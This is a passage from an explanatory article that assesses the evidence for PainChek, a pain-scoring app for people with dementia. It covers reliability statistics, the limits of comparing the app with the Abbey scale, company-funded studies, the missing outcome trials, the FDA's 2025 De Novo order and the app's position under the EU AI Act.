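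Two people can also get different results from the same patient at the same time. In the London study, two observers using PainChek independently chose the same category 78% of the time when patients were at rest. Most patients were in the "no pain" category, so the observers would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.15. A statistic designed for such lopsided data gave 0.76, and the ICC for the total scores was 0.69. The ICC rose to 0.78 when the researchers dropped six checklist items that depend on knowing the patient for a week, so a hospital might get more consistent scores with a shorter checklist.

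### What agreement with the Abbey scale proves

An unreliable comparison scale limits how well any tool can seem to perform. The formula for measurement error that applied to pain ratings and behaviour gives the limit, if we assume that the two tools measure exactly the same thing:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of one tool × reliability of the other)

Even if PainChek and the Abbey scale both measured only pain, their random errors would keep the correlation between them near √(0.73 × 0.59), or about 0.66. Some of the disagreement in the trial may therefore come from errors in the Abbey scale, as PainChek's developer points out. PainChek may even be the better tool, but comparing it with the Abbey scale alone cannot show this, because any improvement on the Abbey scale would count as an error.

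Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Two tools that measured distress perfectly, and pain only through distress, would have the same ceiling. If PainChek's correlation with the Abbey scale reached the full 0.66, and the Abbey scale's correlation with pain were 0.6, PainChek's correlation with pain could still be anything from about −0.2 to 1.

The UK study by Babicova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82, well above the 0.66 ceiling. In one care home, a researcher used PainChek while a nurse used the Abbey scale on 22 residents, 302 times in all. The ceiling depends on the reliability of the tools in a particular study, and the US figures come from repeated assessments. In the UK study, both observers watched the same resident at the same moment, so a passing groan would raise both scores, even though it would count as error on a retest. The ceiling for simultaneous observations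 can therefore be higher.

The two scales also share much of their content, since both include voice, the face, body language, behaviour and physical signs, so a correlation of 0.82 adds little evidence that the behaviour comes from pain. The correlation doesn't test the camera separately either, because it compares total scores. To test whether the nine facial points improve the result, a study would need to compare the full 42-point score with the 33-point checklist alone, preferably by how well each responds to effective pain relief.

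PainChek's involvement in the research is another reason to want such a test. Brett and Severn found that people within the company had funded or conducted every study of the adult app then available, including the UK one. Each study had fewer than 40 participants, at least 90% of whom were white, and used the Abbey scale as its only comparator. The US trial was larger and more diverse, with 29% of residents Black and 19% Hispanic, but PainChek staff helped to run it, and the registry copy published by Veeva lists two of them as its central contacts. Sampson and colleagues, who work outside the company at a London university and hospital trust, got less favourable results. The company's data are not necessarily wrong, but independent researchers would have less reason to choose the Abbey scale, against which the developers had set PainChek's cut-offs, as the main comparator.

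### Whether acting on the score helps patients

In 2021 Babicova and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported the effect of PainChek on clinical outcomes. Two years later Brett and Severn found no studies of whether it improved pain management, and none that reported safety outcomes or cost-effectiveness. An Australian analysis estimated the benefits at $1.4 billion over ten years, but it assumed rather than showed that PainChek would cut the years lost to disability by 5% among people with dementia and moderate pain.

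Later evidence comes mostly from surveys and company reports. PainChek's *Pain Assessment Guidelines and Frameworks* summarises an evaluation of the Australian rollout in which 83% of respondents said that sharing the results had led to a change in treatment, including prescriptions. If their recollections are right, the scores influence care, but this doesn't show whether the residents were better off. A change in prescription could mean relief for an overlooked injury or an unnecessary sedating drug.

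*Care professionals' perceptions of the use of PainChek®*, a survey of 28 staff in Scotland, found that 75% thought the app helped them assess and manage pain. About a third thought it had problems that could affect patient care. In 2025, Stockhead's *PainChek shows major clinical and cost benefits in Scottish aged care trial* reported PainChek's account of a pilot in Scottish care homes. The Scottish government was reviewing the results. Until researchers publish the pilot's design and comparison group, readers cannot tell whether the app caused the reported benefits.

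Even a measured improvement may have several causes. *Clinical impact of a multifaceted intervention aimed at decreasing distress* (Baird, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes Reconnect, a UK programme that introduced the PainChek app in January 2021. Staff shared the scores with a mental health team that was reviewing residents' psychiatric drugs. But the programme also created a workshop and a laundry room for residents to use, and aimed to double their time outdoors. If distress fell, no one could tell how much was due to the app.

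Better assessment does not automatically lead to better treatment, and a more accurate pain score will not help much if staff do not act on the scores they already have. In *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026) studied 156 residents of seven nursing homes in Maryland and found no clear relationship between the pain that staff or researchers recorded and the treatment that residents received. The study did not use PainChek or count drugs that staff gave only as needed, and successful treatment would also weaken the relationship by removing the pain.

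In the same study, staff used an observational scale with only 14 of the 66 residents who had moderate to severe impairment. They asked most of the others to recall their pain over the previous five days, which people with such poor memory can rarely do. Researchers who observed the residents during activities found signs of pain in 27% of them, while staff identified pain in 13% by asking them. A home could therefore identify more residents in pain by using a free paper checklist. PainChek may help in practice because it makes staff complete a checklist, rather than because it analyses facial expressions.

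A fair trial would randomly assign care homes to use either PainChek or a paper scale, with the same treatment guidelines in both groups. It would compare agitation, falls, drowsiness and painkiller use, recorded by people who did not know which tool each home used. PainChek cost 50 Canadian dollars per bed per year in 2023, so even a small benefit could justify the price. But the price does not include the harm to residents who go untreated because of a wrong "no pain" result.

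### What the US regulator allowed

In an order issued on 6 October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration created a new category called "pain assessment software in non-communicative adults" (FDA, 2025). The agency reviewed PainChek Adult through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market, and placed it in Class II, the middle of three levels of regulatory control.

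The permission covers only non-verbal nursing home residents diagnosed with moderate to severe dementia. Trained doctors, nurses, nursing assistants, clinical psychologists, and physical and occupational therapists may use the app. It is a prescription device, and the agency intends it for use alongside other information, not as a stand-alone diagnostic tool. The wider device category is limited to conscious adults who cannot communicate their current pain.

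The US permission would therefore not cover the London hospital patients, sedated patients, people with dementia who can still describe their pain, or people without dementia. It would also not cover babies, for whom PainChek sells a different app in other countries. That app scores the face from a three-second video, with no checklist, so the evidence for the adult app's total score does not apply to it.

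The FDA identified two main dangers. A score that is too high could lead to inappropriate treatment, and one that is too low could leave pain untreated. To control them, it set these conditions, which it calls special controls:

- clinical testing in the intended patients, with accuracy and retest reliability measured against a relevant clinical reference standard
- software testing, a hazard analysis and a detailed description of the algorithm
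- evidence that users can operate the device and interpret its output from the instructions alone
- labelling that describes the test results, the people whose data trained the algorithm and the groups for whom it may not work

The conditions do not require evidence that residents' pain improves. The agency also does not treat the score as a direct measurement of pain, since the device only assists professionals, who must consider all the other clinical information. Missing the target for mild pain is less of a problem in that limited role than it would be if the device decided treatment. A competitor can now seek clearance for a similar product but must also meet the special controls. If it chooses the Abbey scale as its reference standard, it will face the same ceiling and the same doubt about what agreement with the scale means.

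### Pain under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates software that infers emotions from faces or other biometric data. Recital 18, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the binding articles, lists emotions such as sadness, anger and disgust but excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. Software that only scores pain is therefore not an emotion recognition system under the Act. This exclusion fits poorly with the IASP's definition of pain as both sensory and emotional.

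The distinction has legal consequences. Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also lists other emotion recognition as a high-risk use and requires organisations to tell people when such software is used on them. A product that estimates pain from probabilities of sadness and fear, as Uejima and colleagues' system does, may fall under these rules because it infers emotions to calculate its pain score.

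Pain software can still be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body to assess it before sale. Babicova and colleagues describe PainChek as a Class 1 device in Europe, the lowest-risk class, for which manufacturers can mostly certify their own products. But the EU's newer medical device rules put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class, with transition periods for older products. A pain app that moves up a class would need outside assessment and so become high-risk, and its maker would have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

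The high-risk duties for medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026. Under the Act as adopted, they start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. The high-risk duties for emotion recognition were originally due to start in August 2026, and the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The duty to tell people about emotion recognition also dates from August 2026, and the proposal left it in place.

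For now, a European care home using PainChek mainly has to follow medical device and data protection law. Data protection law matters because the system stores facial images and health records of people who often cannot consent. Neither the US order nor the EU rules establish whether a score is accurate for a particular resident, so staff still have to examine a person who seems to be in pain when the app reports none.
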